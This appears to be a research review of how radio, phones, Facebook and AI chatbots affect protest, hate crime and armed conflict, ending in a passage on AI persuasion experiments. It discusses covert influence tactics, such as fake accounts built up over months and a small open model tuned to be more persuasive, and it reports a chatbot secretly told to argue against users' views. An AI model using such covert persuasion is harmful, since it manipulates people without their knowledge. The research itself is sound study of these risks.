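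Rwandans could listen to the radio in many places outside their homes. Researchers had found that rural men in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and listened in bars, markets and minibuses. Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. If such habits were common, villages with very different coverage might have heard almost the same broadcasts.

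Errors in predicted reception affect the size of the estimate more than its direction. When a measure of exposure contains random errors, the estimated effect is usually too small. If people in villages without reception heard RTLM anyway, the calculation that sets coverage to zero also misses the station's effect on them. The errors could create a false effect only if they were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggested that a government resettlement programme could have created such a link. It had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the terrain may have influenced both where they settled and how accurately the software predicted their reception. He did not show that this had happened.

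Danning also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's model out of sample. He repeatedly fitted it to three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest by their predicted number of prosecutions. Given two random villages, the model ranked the one with more prosecutions higher 64.4% of the time with the radio variable and 64.5% of the time without it. For militia violence, the figure was 63.7% with or without the radio variable.

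This is weak evidence against an effect of radio, because the test could hardly have come out differently even if the effect were real. Communes account for 72% of the variation in coverage, which leaves a standard deviation of only about 12 percentage points among villages in the same commune. With a coefficient of 0.5, a difference of that size changes prosecutions by about 6%. Twenty villages in the sample had no prosecutions, while the average village in Rwanda had more than 300, so dropping coverage would rarely change which of two villages ranks higher.

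Danning also points out that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing when she compared whole communes. But that comparison loses the main advantage of the village data. RTLM's signal was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the rebels advanced first, so a comparison between regions could hide an effect of the broadcasts. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm had found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage.

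Danning accepted that RTLM probably had some effect. None of the three researchers thinks that radio caused the genocide, but all think it contributed, so they disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. RTLM probably increased participation, especially in militias, but the estimate of 10% could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The village comparison also misses any effect the station had on the country as a whole. If RTLM helped extremists in Kigali defeat moderates in the first days, as Straus thought plausible, that would have affected villages both with and without reception.

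### Nazi radio and Serbian radio

Danning cited research on Nazi Germany as evidence that propaganda mostly influences people who already lean its way. That study, published in 2015 by the economist Maja Adena and colleagues, compared German districts and cities with stronger and weaker radio signals. The case is unusually informative because the political slant of the broadcasts reversed. From 1929 to 1932, radio news favoured the democratic government and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts.

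The effect of radio changed with its content. Adena and colleagues estimated that without radio, the Nazis would have won about 4 percentage points more in September 1930, when they won about 18% of the vote, and about 3 points less in March 1933, when they won about 44%. Because the effect reversed, it can't be explained simply by places with good reception having supported the Nazis more to begin with.

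The study also measured how people behaved towards Jews after the Nazis had consolidated power. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised the number of Jews deported from a city by 21% and the number of antisemitic letters from the city to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* by 22%. Adena and colleagues linked the increase in deportations to denunciations by ordinary Germans. They found no clear effect on attacks against synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised most of these and needed little help from the public.

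These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. Adena and colleagues used pogroms in 1349, when mobs in many German cities blamed Jews for the Black Death, as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In cities with such a pogrom, the effect of Nazi radio was roughly three times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community in 1349 but no pogrom, the same increase in signal strength reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues attribute these reductions to listeners who recognised the propaganda as false, and so trusted the regime less and may have become more willing to protect Jews.

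A pogrom six centuries earlier is a distant indicator of what people believed in 1937. Radio also had stronger effects where a far-right antisemitic party had won more votes in 1924, a more recent measure, and typically had no effect where the party's support had been lowest. The evidence that propaganda works better on people already hostile to its targets is therefore firmer than the evidence that it backfires on tolerant people. Writing a letter or informing on a neighbour carried little risk under a government that encouraged both, whereas joining a rebellion can be fatal.

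*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) studied Croatian villages about a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats. Serbia's public radio was intended for Serbs at home, but many Croats near the border listened to it, mostly for its non-political content. Villages that could receive it had more votes for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and more graffiti insulting Serbs. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

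The Serbian broadcasters' nationalism offended Croatian listeners who remembered the war and made them more hostile to Serbs, although the broadcasters had not been trying to persuade Croats of anything. A covert operator could provoke the same reaction deliberately by posing as the enemy, and would not need the audience's trust. But DellaVigna and colleagues found effects on votes and graffiti, which are much less serious than armed conflict, and they found them in a region with fresh memories of one of Europe's deadliest wars since 1945.

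### Broadcasts that lowered violence or hostility

The radio study closest to civil conflict in the strict sense concerns efforts to end one. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from Uganda, filled its ranks largely by abducting children and later moved into neighbouring countries. Ugandan stations broadcast "come home" messages urging its fighters to desert. According to *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016), international organisations later worked with the military to broadcast the same messages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic.

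Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, divided the affected area into grid cells and followed each one over time. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used variation in coverage caused by hills, and they also used year-to-year changes in the broadcasts. More messaging led to more defections, fewer deaths, less violence against civilians and fewer clashes with security forces. The working-paper version attributed the fall in violence to the defections, but also found that the LRA looted more to survive as it lost fighters. The American Economic Association's summary of the study reported that the broadcasts worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when peanut prices were high, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

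This is the clearest evidence that broadcasts can affect an organised armed group and not just a crowd. However, it concerns the intensity of a conflict that was already years old, and the result may not apply to recruitment. Many LRA fighters had never chosen to join, so they may have needed only a reason to believe that they could leave safely. Persuading a civilian with a home and a job to join a rebel group is presumably much harder.

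Radio also seems to have reduced ethnic hostility in Rwanda after the genocide. The new government promoted a single Rwandan identity on Radio Rwanda, the same station that had shown no effect on violence in Yanagizawa-Drott's study. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) again compared villages that had reception with villages where hills blocked the signal. They tested 438 people in 52 villages, mostly through tasks and games rather than direct questions.

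In one task, participants matched statements to pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men. Someone who tends to confuse one Hutu with another, but not a Hutu with a Tutsi, is sorting people by ethnicity. About 86% of participants did this, but the share was 10–13 percentage points lower in villages with reception. Participants in those villages were about 16 points more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task. In a game where players decided how much money to entrust to someone else, they offered 47% more to members of the other group, while their trust in their own group was unchanged.

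Rwanda is a repressive state where people can go to prison for showing ethnic prejudice, so participants might have hidden their real views. To test for this, Blouin and Mukand had some people play the trust game in private and others in public. In villages without reception, players offered over 25% more when others could see them, which suggests that they were performing for an audience. In villages with reception, public and private offers were similar. This is fairly good evidence that radio changed how people behaved when nobody was watching, but the study did not measure violence.

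The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had earlier tested the idea with a randomised experiment. Groups of Rwandans met once a month for a year to listen to a radio drama, four 20-minute episodes at a time. Some heard a story about reconciliation between two communities, and others heard one about health. According to Blouin and Mukand, the reconciliation drama made listeners more tolerant of dissent and more open to marriage between ethnic groups. Paluck found that it changed their ideas of what other people considered normal much more than their own beliefs about prejudice and violence. If hateful broadcasts work in the same way, surveys of personal opinion could miss much of their effect.

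### Conditions behind the large effects

RTLM and Nazi radio had state backing, broadcast to audiences in which hostility was already widespread, and faced little competition once the regimes were in control. RTLM's listeners had also come to trust it. Two stations are too few to show which of these conditions matter most, and researchers tend to study notorious broadcasters. Danning also cites less dramatic cases, in which West German television had no detectable effect on protests in East Germany and African countries with more radios had less collective violence.

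A covert foreign campaign could most easily meet the condition of prior hostility, because it can choose a country where people already fear one another. It would have the most difficulty supplying official backing. RTLM told Hutus that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that it would treat those who refused as accomplices. Listeners had good reason to believe this, since soldiers and militias were killing thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A foreign campaign can't use a few thousand fake accounts to protect killers from arrest or punish people who stay at home.

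Official backing may not be necessary where people already have a reason to fight. Danning mentions a study which found that resistance activity in Italy late in the Second World War varied with reception of the BBC. But the BBC was openly foreign, and listeners had reason to take it seriously because Allied armies were fighting in Italy. A covert campaign has to hide its sponsor, whose backing might otherwise make its promises believable.

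Audiences take time to trust a source. RTLM spent nine months attracting listeners with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows before the genocide began. On the morning after the president's death, RTLM reported the news while Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music. An automated campaign could similarly run entertaining accounts for months before using them for propaganda, or it could take over a source that people already trust.

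Rival sources also seem to weaken propaganda. Most rural Rwandans got their news only from radio, and RTLM's effect was about half as large in communes where primary schooling was one standard deviation higher. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes this to literate people having access to less extreme newspapers. A foreign campaign on social media has to compete with many other sources, though perhaps not in a language with few speakers or during an internet shutdown that leaves few channels working. Competition does not always cancel propaganda's effect, since German radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 while the country still had a free press.

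A government that used AI to spread its own propaganda could meet all four conditions. It could also rely on police, soldiers and local officials to organise violence, as Rwanda's government did, so it would depend less on AI than a foreign operator would.

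## Studies of phones, the internet and social media

Radio listeners can only receive messages, but people with phones can also organise, spread their own stories and inform on their neighbours. Most research on phones and social media therefore estimates the effect of access to the technology as a whole, not of a particular message. A new phone mast near a village gives residents access to rumours and propaganda, but also to market prices, a police hotline and calls from relatives. Phones and social media are still closer than radio to the channels an AI-driven operation would use, and several of the studies measure armed conflict.

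### Phone coverage and armed violence

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres wide. They recorded whether each square had mobile phone coverage in 2007 and whether organised violence killed anyone there in 2008. About 37% of the squares had coverage and 3.3% had deadly violence.

They then adjusted for population, income, mountains, earlier conflict and distance from the capital and the border. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage raised this to about 1.5% in their simplest model and to nearly 4% in the model that compared squares only within the same country.

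Their explanation is that phones help rebels cooperate. Fighters risk their lives while everyone on their side shares the benefits of victory, so each has a reason to let others do the fighting. A commander with a phone can check on distant units, time attacks and arrange a retreat. Many of these areas had never had landlines, so mobile phones were the first way to talk to anyone far away. Phones can also spread news of killings by the army, which may win the rebels support, and this is the only one of these effects that resembles propaganda.

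The result is less solid than the range of models suggests. When Pierskalla and Hollenbach allowed for violence in neighbouring squares the year before, the effect in the simpler models just missed even the loosest usual standard of statistical significance, though it remained strong in models that accounted for differences between countries. They also tried to rule out reverse causation by predicting coverage from the quality of each country's business regulation, which they thought unlikely to affect violence in any other way. They estimated with this method that coverage raised the chance of violence by 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence. Well-regulated countries probably differ from badly regulated ones in other ways that affect violence, which the method did not account for.

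The study also measures where violence happens, including militia fights and attacks on civilians, rather than whether a new civil conflict begins. The data would show the same pattern if an existing rebel group moved its operations to places with better reception.

In Iraq, by contrast, insurgents carried out fewer successful attacks where phone coverage had expanded. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found this in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* by comparing how attacks changed in districts where the network grew with how they changed elsewhere. Residents can use phones to report insurgents without being seen going to the police, and soldiers can listen to insurgents' calls. According to Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?*, intercepted calls played a key role in leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq.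 The article also notes that insurgents can use phones to set off bombs.

Rebels seem to disagree about who gains more from phone networks. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, note that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked the networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep the network running. If phones reduced attacks in Iraq, the insurgents there may have misjudged their interests or valued phones for other purposes, such as spreading propaganda.

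Both results could be correct. Informing works only if civilians want to help the government and the government has police or soldiers who can act on a tip. American and Iraqi forces had large surveillance and informant programmes, and Pierskalla and Hollenbach doubted that most African governments could match them. If this explanation is right, a new communication technology is most dangerous where state capacity is low, which is also where Fearon and Laitin found that most civil wars start.

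### More violence, or more reports of it

The difference between Africa and Iraq may instead reflect how attacks were recorded. Dafoe and Lyall, in *From cell phones to conflict?*, noted that the studies linking phones to more violence relied on news reports, while the Iraqi study used military records of attacks. Witnesses with phones can call journalists, so phone coverage could increase the number of attacks recorded without increasing the number that occur.

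Suppose violence occurs in 10 of every 100 squares, with or without phone coverage. Reporters hear about it in six of every ten violent squares without coverage and nine of every ten with it. The data would then show violence in 6% of squares without coverage and 9% of squares with it, an apparent increase of 50%, even though phones had no effect on violence.

*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2016) tested this in Afghanistan, where both news reports and military records of the violence exist. News organisations had reported only about 30% of the insurgent attacks that killed someone. According to Dafoe and Lyall, when Weidmann applied Pierskalla and Hollenbach's method to each record, phone coverage was associated with more violence in the news reports but had no relationship with violence in the military records. Weidmann then found that the association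 in the African data weakened as the death toll rose and almost vanished for the deadliest events, which journalists are likely to hear about even without phone coverage.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach had already tried to limit reporting bias by counting only fatal events and recording only whether a square had any, not how many. They also found that the effect of coverage was weaker far from the capital, where reporting bias ought to be strongest. But Dafoe and Lyall cite a study by Catie Bailard, covering more countries, in which the association was stronger in rural areas, as one would expect from reporting bias.

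*A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) followed up Weidmann's work with sensitivity analyses, which test how strong a bias would have to be to change a result. By a rough hand calculation, coverage would only have to raise the chance that violence is reported from 50% to 75% to lift the recorded chance of violence from 1% to 1.5%, as in Pierskalla and Hollenbach's simplest model. Lifting the recorded chance to nearly 4%, as in their comparison within countries, would require coverage to raise the chance of a report from about 20% to 80%. Reporting bias could easily explain the first estimate, but explaining the second would also require some other error.

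Better reporting can't explain the fall in attacks in Iraq, because phones should have increased the number of attacks reported to soldiers. The Iraqi finding is therefore more reliable than the African one, although it comes from a single country under foreign occupation. The same reporting bias will affect any study of AI. Journalists and researchers now use language models to translate and search local news, so the number of recorded attacks could rise as AI use grows, even if nobody had used it for propaganda.

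### Facebook in new languages

Facebook opened to the world in English in September 2006 and then added other languages, reaching 81 by March 2016. Fergusson and Molina (2020), in *Facebook Causes Protests*, treated each new language as a natural experiment. A French version makes Facebook more useful to people in Ivory Coast, but the company is unlikely to have timed it to suit Ivorian politics.

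For each month from 2000 to 2015, the researchers calculated the share of people in each of 240 countries and territories who could use Facebook in their first language. In Canada, this share was 59.6% when the English version appeared, 61.4% after the Spanish one and 83% after the French one. They then tested whether protests increased when the share rose, allowing each country to have its own long-term trend. In African survey data, having Facebook in one's own language made a person about 11 percentage points more likely to use Facebook or Twitter.

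Fergusson and Molina estimate that the world would have had 14–26% fewer protests in those years without Facebook. Protests did not rise before a new language version appeared, which makes it unlikely that the company was responding to unrest. Reporting bias is a smaller worry here than in the phone studies because the pattern also appears in surveys, where people with Facebook in their language were about 10% more likely to say they had protested. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova similarly found that Russian cities where the social network VK had spread further had more and larger protests after the disputed election of December 2011.

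Facebook seems to have increased protests without changing people's political opinions. Trust in institutions, satisfaction with the government and support for democracy did not worsen among people who gained access. Fergusson and Molina conclude that coordination mattered more than persuasion, which fits the theories that people act because they expect others to. However, the surveys did not ask about hatred of other ethnic groups, so those attitudes could have changed unnoticed.

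Most surprisingly, when the share of people with Facebook in their own language rose by one standard deviation, the number of civil conflicts in a country fell by about 5% of a standard deviation. Conflicts with 25 to 1,000 battle deaths a year and those with more than 1,000 both declined. In standard deviations, the fall in conflicts is about as large as the lower estimate of the rise in protests. If Facebook improves the reporting of violence, the true fall would be larger than measured.

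Fergusson and Molina suggest two reasons why Facebook might reduce conflict. First, protest may give people a way to express anger that would otherwise turn violent. In support of this, they found that Facebook reduced conflict most in countries with a history of it, and that people with access were more likely to feel free to say what they thought. Second, armed men may hold back when the world can see what they do. Facebook's effect was about half as large where press freedom was one standard deviation higher, as one would expect if newspapers there were already exposing abuses. Both tests are only suggestive, because countries with a violent past or a restricted press differ from others in many respects.

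The main result also has limitations. The study counts conflicts under way in a given year, so the result may reflect wars ending sooner rather than fewer wars starting. The data end in 2015. The study covers only 81 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so it provides the least evidence about small and often excluded groups.

An average effect is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because Facebook might cause some violence through rumours and prevent more by exposing abuses or giving people another way to express anger. An operator who floods the platform with false rumours could increase the harm without adding to the benefits. Fake eyewitness footage might also reduce the benefits, since a massacre is easier to deny when people distrust all videos. The study does make it unlikely that connecting angry people to each other is enough by itself to start wars.

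Governments can use the same tools. In the least democratic places, Facebook also increased protests against the opposition. It had no measurable effect on coups, democracy or the quality of government anywhere.

### Myanmar

Myanmar is the case most often cited as proof that social media can cause mass killing. Very few people there had internet access before 2014. An estimated 10 million used Facebook by 2016 and 20 million by 2018, usually on phones sold with the app preinstalled. In 2016 the company launched Free Basics, a free and limited version of its service, there. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* quotes an employee who worked on the company's expansion programme and could not remember anyone directly asking its leaders whether there were safeguards.

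In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army drove much of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State in the west of the country. Coda Story reports that the massacres of 2016 and 2017 killed at least 6,700 people and that over 700,000 fled to Bangladesh.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hatred. But the mission also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to violence, so it did not claim to have measured the effect. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Myanmar's army had run a large covert campaign on Facebook, in which hundreds of military personnel posed as fans of pop stars and national heroes. In 2017 military intelligence had also warned both Buddhists and Muslims that the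 other side was about to attack. These warnings were meant to make each side fear being struck first, and human staff spread them without generative AI.

The army also did most of the killing, and soldiers under orders did not need Facebook to identify their targets. Under UCDP's rules, the massacre of Rohingya civilians is one-sided violence, not the onset of a civil conflict, and Myanmar's army had been fighting ethnic armed groups for decades. As with RTLM in Rwanda, propaganda may have helped a state commit atrocities that it already had the means to commit. It may also have made the public more willing to accept them, an effect that a count of violent events can't measure.

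Two researchers have used phone coverage to look for a wider effect on Myanmar's ethnic conflicts. Bergren (2017) proposed that cheaper communication might help explain why they had become more frequent, and compared ethnic territories with better and worse coverage before and after phones became affordable. Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, used coverage as a stand-in for Facebook access, because most people there went online through its app. Access was not associated with more frequent or more intense conflict, except around the Rohingya crisis, where suggestive evidence linked it with a slightly higher probability of conflict.

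In a 2021 version of the paper, Tähtinen reported that social media had reduced conflict on average. The later version found no average effect, so the combined results are probably best read as showing no clear effect. The exception for the Rohingya region also needs care, since witnesses with phones could have reported more of the violence there.

Tähtinen's method compares areas with and without coverage, so it would also miss some of the effects people worry about most. If Facebook posts hardened opinion among officers in the capital, or persuaded politicians that the public would applaud a massacre, the consequences would have reached villages with and without a signal.

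Myanmar's coup of February 2021 provided another natural experiment. Facebook became the centre of the resistance, and about six weeks after the coup the army ordered phone companies to cut off mobile data nationwide. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig used a map of signal strength to estimate how many people in each township had been online. The shutdown cut off more people in well-connected townships, so if the internet had an effect, the change after the shutdown should be larger there.

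Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8–9%. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians did not change in the same way. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protests. By then the army was arresting people for what they wrote on Facebook, its supporters were posting large numbers of threats there, and a smaller share of posts dealt with politics.

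Poor reporting alone is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect on violence, because a shutdown should keep some news of clashes from getting out and so make violence appear to fall. But the period just after the first shutdown may have been too short to reveal an effect on rebellion. Armed groups take time to build, and opponents of the coup formed many of theirs from about May 2021.

*Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of the findings by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), reports that in the long run, however, internet access was associated with more political violence and more military control. IPA supported the project in its early stages. Of the results from Myanmar, this one most favours the idea that the internet feeds armed conflict. But it is weaker evidence than the shutdown, because towns with a good signal tend to be larger and closer to main roads, and both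 sides in a civil war want to hold such places.

### Attacks on refugees and minorities

The evidence of harm is much stronger for hate crimes. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017, ranging from vandalism to arson and assault. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people used the page.

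News coverage could also explain that pattern. Posts about refugees increase when refugees are in the news, and towns with many AfD supporters might react more strongly to the same news on television. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at times when Facebook or a local internet connection failed, since people could still watch television but couldn't see the posts, and technical faults have nothing to do with refugees. During outages, the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared.

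An outage of a few hours or days can show that Facebook influences when people attack, but it may not show whether Facebook changes the total number of attacks, because some attackers might have waited. Local Facebook use was also hard to measure because the company does not publish it. To estimate overall use, Müller and Schwarz counted users of the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread, but critics doubted that these users were representative. Müller and Schwarz later found that in the United States, Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims were followed by more anti-Muslim hate crimes in counties where more people used Twitter.

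The Russian evidence covers a longer period and shows more clearly who was affected. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova studied the social network VK. Its founder, Pavel Durov, was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and the first users were mostly his fellow students, who invited friends from home. So VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students there in Durov's years. The researchers compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years earlier or later, which were probably similar in other respects.

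More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The researchers measured that feeling by the 2003 vote for Rodina, a nationalist party, before VK existed. The effect of Nazi radio also depended on existing prejudice. VK's effect was larger for crimes with several attackers than for those with one, which suggests that VK helped people find accomplices. It also seems to have made young and less educated people more xenophobic, according to a survey experiment that let people reveal a hostile opinion without stating it openly.

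Neither the German nor the Russian attackers formed a rebel army. Both countries have strong police forces, and an attack by a few men in such a country usually ends in arrests. It is reasonable to fear that the same attack could set off reprisals where each community has its own militia, but neither study tests this.

Some newer research looks at what people post rather than whether they have access. Sebastian Schutte of PRIO and colleagues found in *PNAS Nexus* that hate-driven content was associated with more violence, and posts promoting harmony between groups with less. Schutte argues that platforms can amplify tensions as well as reflect them. He also notes that fact-checking would miss much of the problem, because religious references are not true or false in the way a news story is. Both kinds of post might partly reflect how likely violence already was, since people in a calm town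 have more reason to write about harmony.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems of interpretation. In July 2019, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues recruited Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They randomly assigned some of them to deactivate their accounts for a week during the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. People argue bitterly online at that time, so one might expect users who stayed off Facebook to become more tolerant.

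People who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups afterwards than people who stayed on it. The effect came mainly from those who lived among their own group and had few chances to meet anyone else. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met ordinary members of other groups, or the conversations they had instead may have been more hostile than the ones they would have had on Facebook.

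Asimovic and colleagues measured attitudes over one week, so Reason's *Using Facebook Actually Reduces Ethnic Tension, New Study Finds* went beyond their results when it took the experiment as evidence that Facebook can make ethnic violence less likely. But when Asimovic, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, they found no clear overall effect even on attitudes. In one of their two rounds, the effect again depended on how mixed people's offline contacts were.

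Results from less ethnically divided settings vary too. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that Americans who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections became somewhat less polarised over policy. In Brazil, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid people not to open images, videos and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks before the 2022 election. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025) reports that participants saw fewer of the false rumours circulating at the time, but became no better at telling true stories from false ones and no less polarised. WhatsApp matters because in much of the world rumours travel through private groups, where researchers can rarely observe them.

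The Brazilian result suggests that rumours don't have strong and immediate effects on opinion. If avoiding most of them for three weeks changes so little, seeing a few more probably changes little too. But people who avoid WhatsApp still live among people who use it. If a rumour makes a whole street expect an attack, a neighbour who missed the message will soon hear about it. Deactivation experiments can't detect effects that spread this way, and those are the effects that matter most in the theories about coordination and fear.

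They also depend on volunteers who will give up an app for money, and probably few of them are close to joining a militia. *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes a much larger experiment in many countries, designed to test whether the effects differ with income, inequality and democracy. The experiment could show whether results from Bosnia or Brazil apply to poorer and more fragile states, though it too concerns effects on individuals.

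### Results by outcome

Taken by outcome, the findings are fairly consistent for protest and hate crime, and they conflict for armed violence.

| Outcome | Findings | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Fergusson and Molina: 14–26% fewer protests worldwide without Facebook. Fertig: Myanmar's first internet shutdown reduced protests, but later ones had no clear effect. | The effect depends on how tightly the government controls the internet. |
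| Hate crime | Müller and Schwarz: more attacks on refugees in Germany when anti-refugee posts increased. Bursztyn and colleagues: more ethnic hate crime in Russia, only in cities that were already nationalist. | Some attacks may have shifted in time. Both countries have strong police. |
| Armed conflict | Pierskalla and Hollenbach: more violence in covered parts of Africa. Shapiro and Weidmann: fewer attacks in Iraq. Fergusson and Molina: fewer civil conflicts worldwide. Tähtinen: no clear effect in Myanmar, with a possible exception in the Rohingya crisis. IPA: more violence in Myanmar in the long run. | Phones improve the reporting of violence. The studies measure where violence occurs or how many conflicts are under way, and none isolates onset. |

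## Experiments on persuasion by AI

In a persuasion experiment, researchers choose a message, randomly decide who receives it and then measure opinions. This makes the cause of any change much clearer than in studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which could change how much participants saw but not what anyone posted. Since about 2024, persuasion experiments have often used chatbots to deliver the message. Nearly all the participants live in Britain or the United States, and most of the outcomes are opinions about policy, so applying the results to a country close to civil conflict requires several further assumptions.

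Before chatbots, studies usually found that political persuasion hardly works. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mailings and other campaign contact, and their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported that political advertisements had small effects across 59 experiments, regardless of message or audience. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large chatbot studies, puts the effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

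In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models, all from American companies, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. On the whole, the models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

### Opinions after a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved about 9 points towards the model's position, and those who had initially disagreed moved about 15. For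 one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

A 200-word message written by an AI model moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41–52% more persuasive. Most propaganda reaches its audience as posts, images and videos rather than conversations, so the 7-point figure is probably the better guide to how much a mass campaign could persuade the people who read it.

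Giving the models personal information about participants increased persuasion by less than half a point, although many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each reader. The number of checkable claims a model made mattered much more. The instructions and training that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. But lying did not seem to make the models persuasive, since telling one of them to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

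Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, free model more persuasive. The model can run on a modest computer. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the small model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An armed group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without depending on a company that might block it.

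*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After about eight hours of studying and practising against the AI, the debaters still moved opinions by only 9.7 points.

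The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A fake account posing as a neighbour would need similar limits, because people rarely answer text messages that quickly or at that length. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts.

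Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operation would have to keep talking to people if it needed them to hold a new opinion for a year, but not if it needed them to believe something only for an evening.

### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to give away money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, others talked to an AI, and others had a conversation about something unrelated. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the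 canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, they had to enter a name and an email address on another website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

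The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect of an operation that mainly gets sympathisers to act.

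These results show that AI can influence behaviour as well as survey answers. But signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus requires little sacrifice, so the results are not direct evidence of whether AI can influence acts that could get someone killed.

### Persuasion that users did not ask for

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the other side openly argued a case. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot hides its purpose. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

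One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

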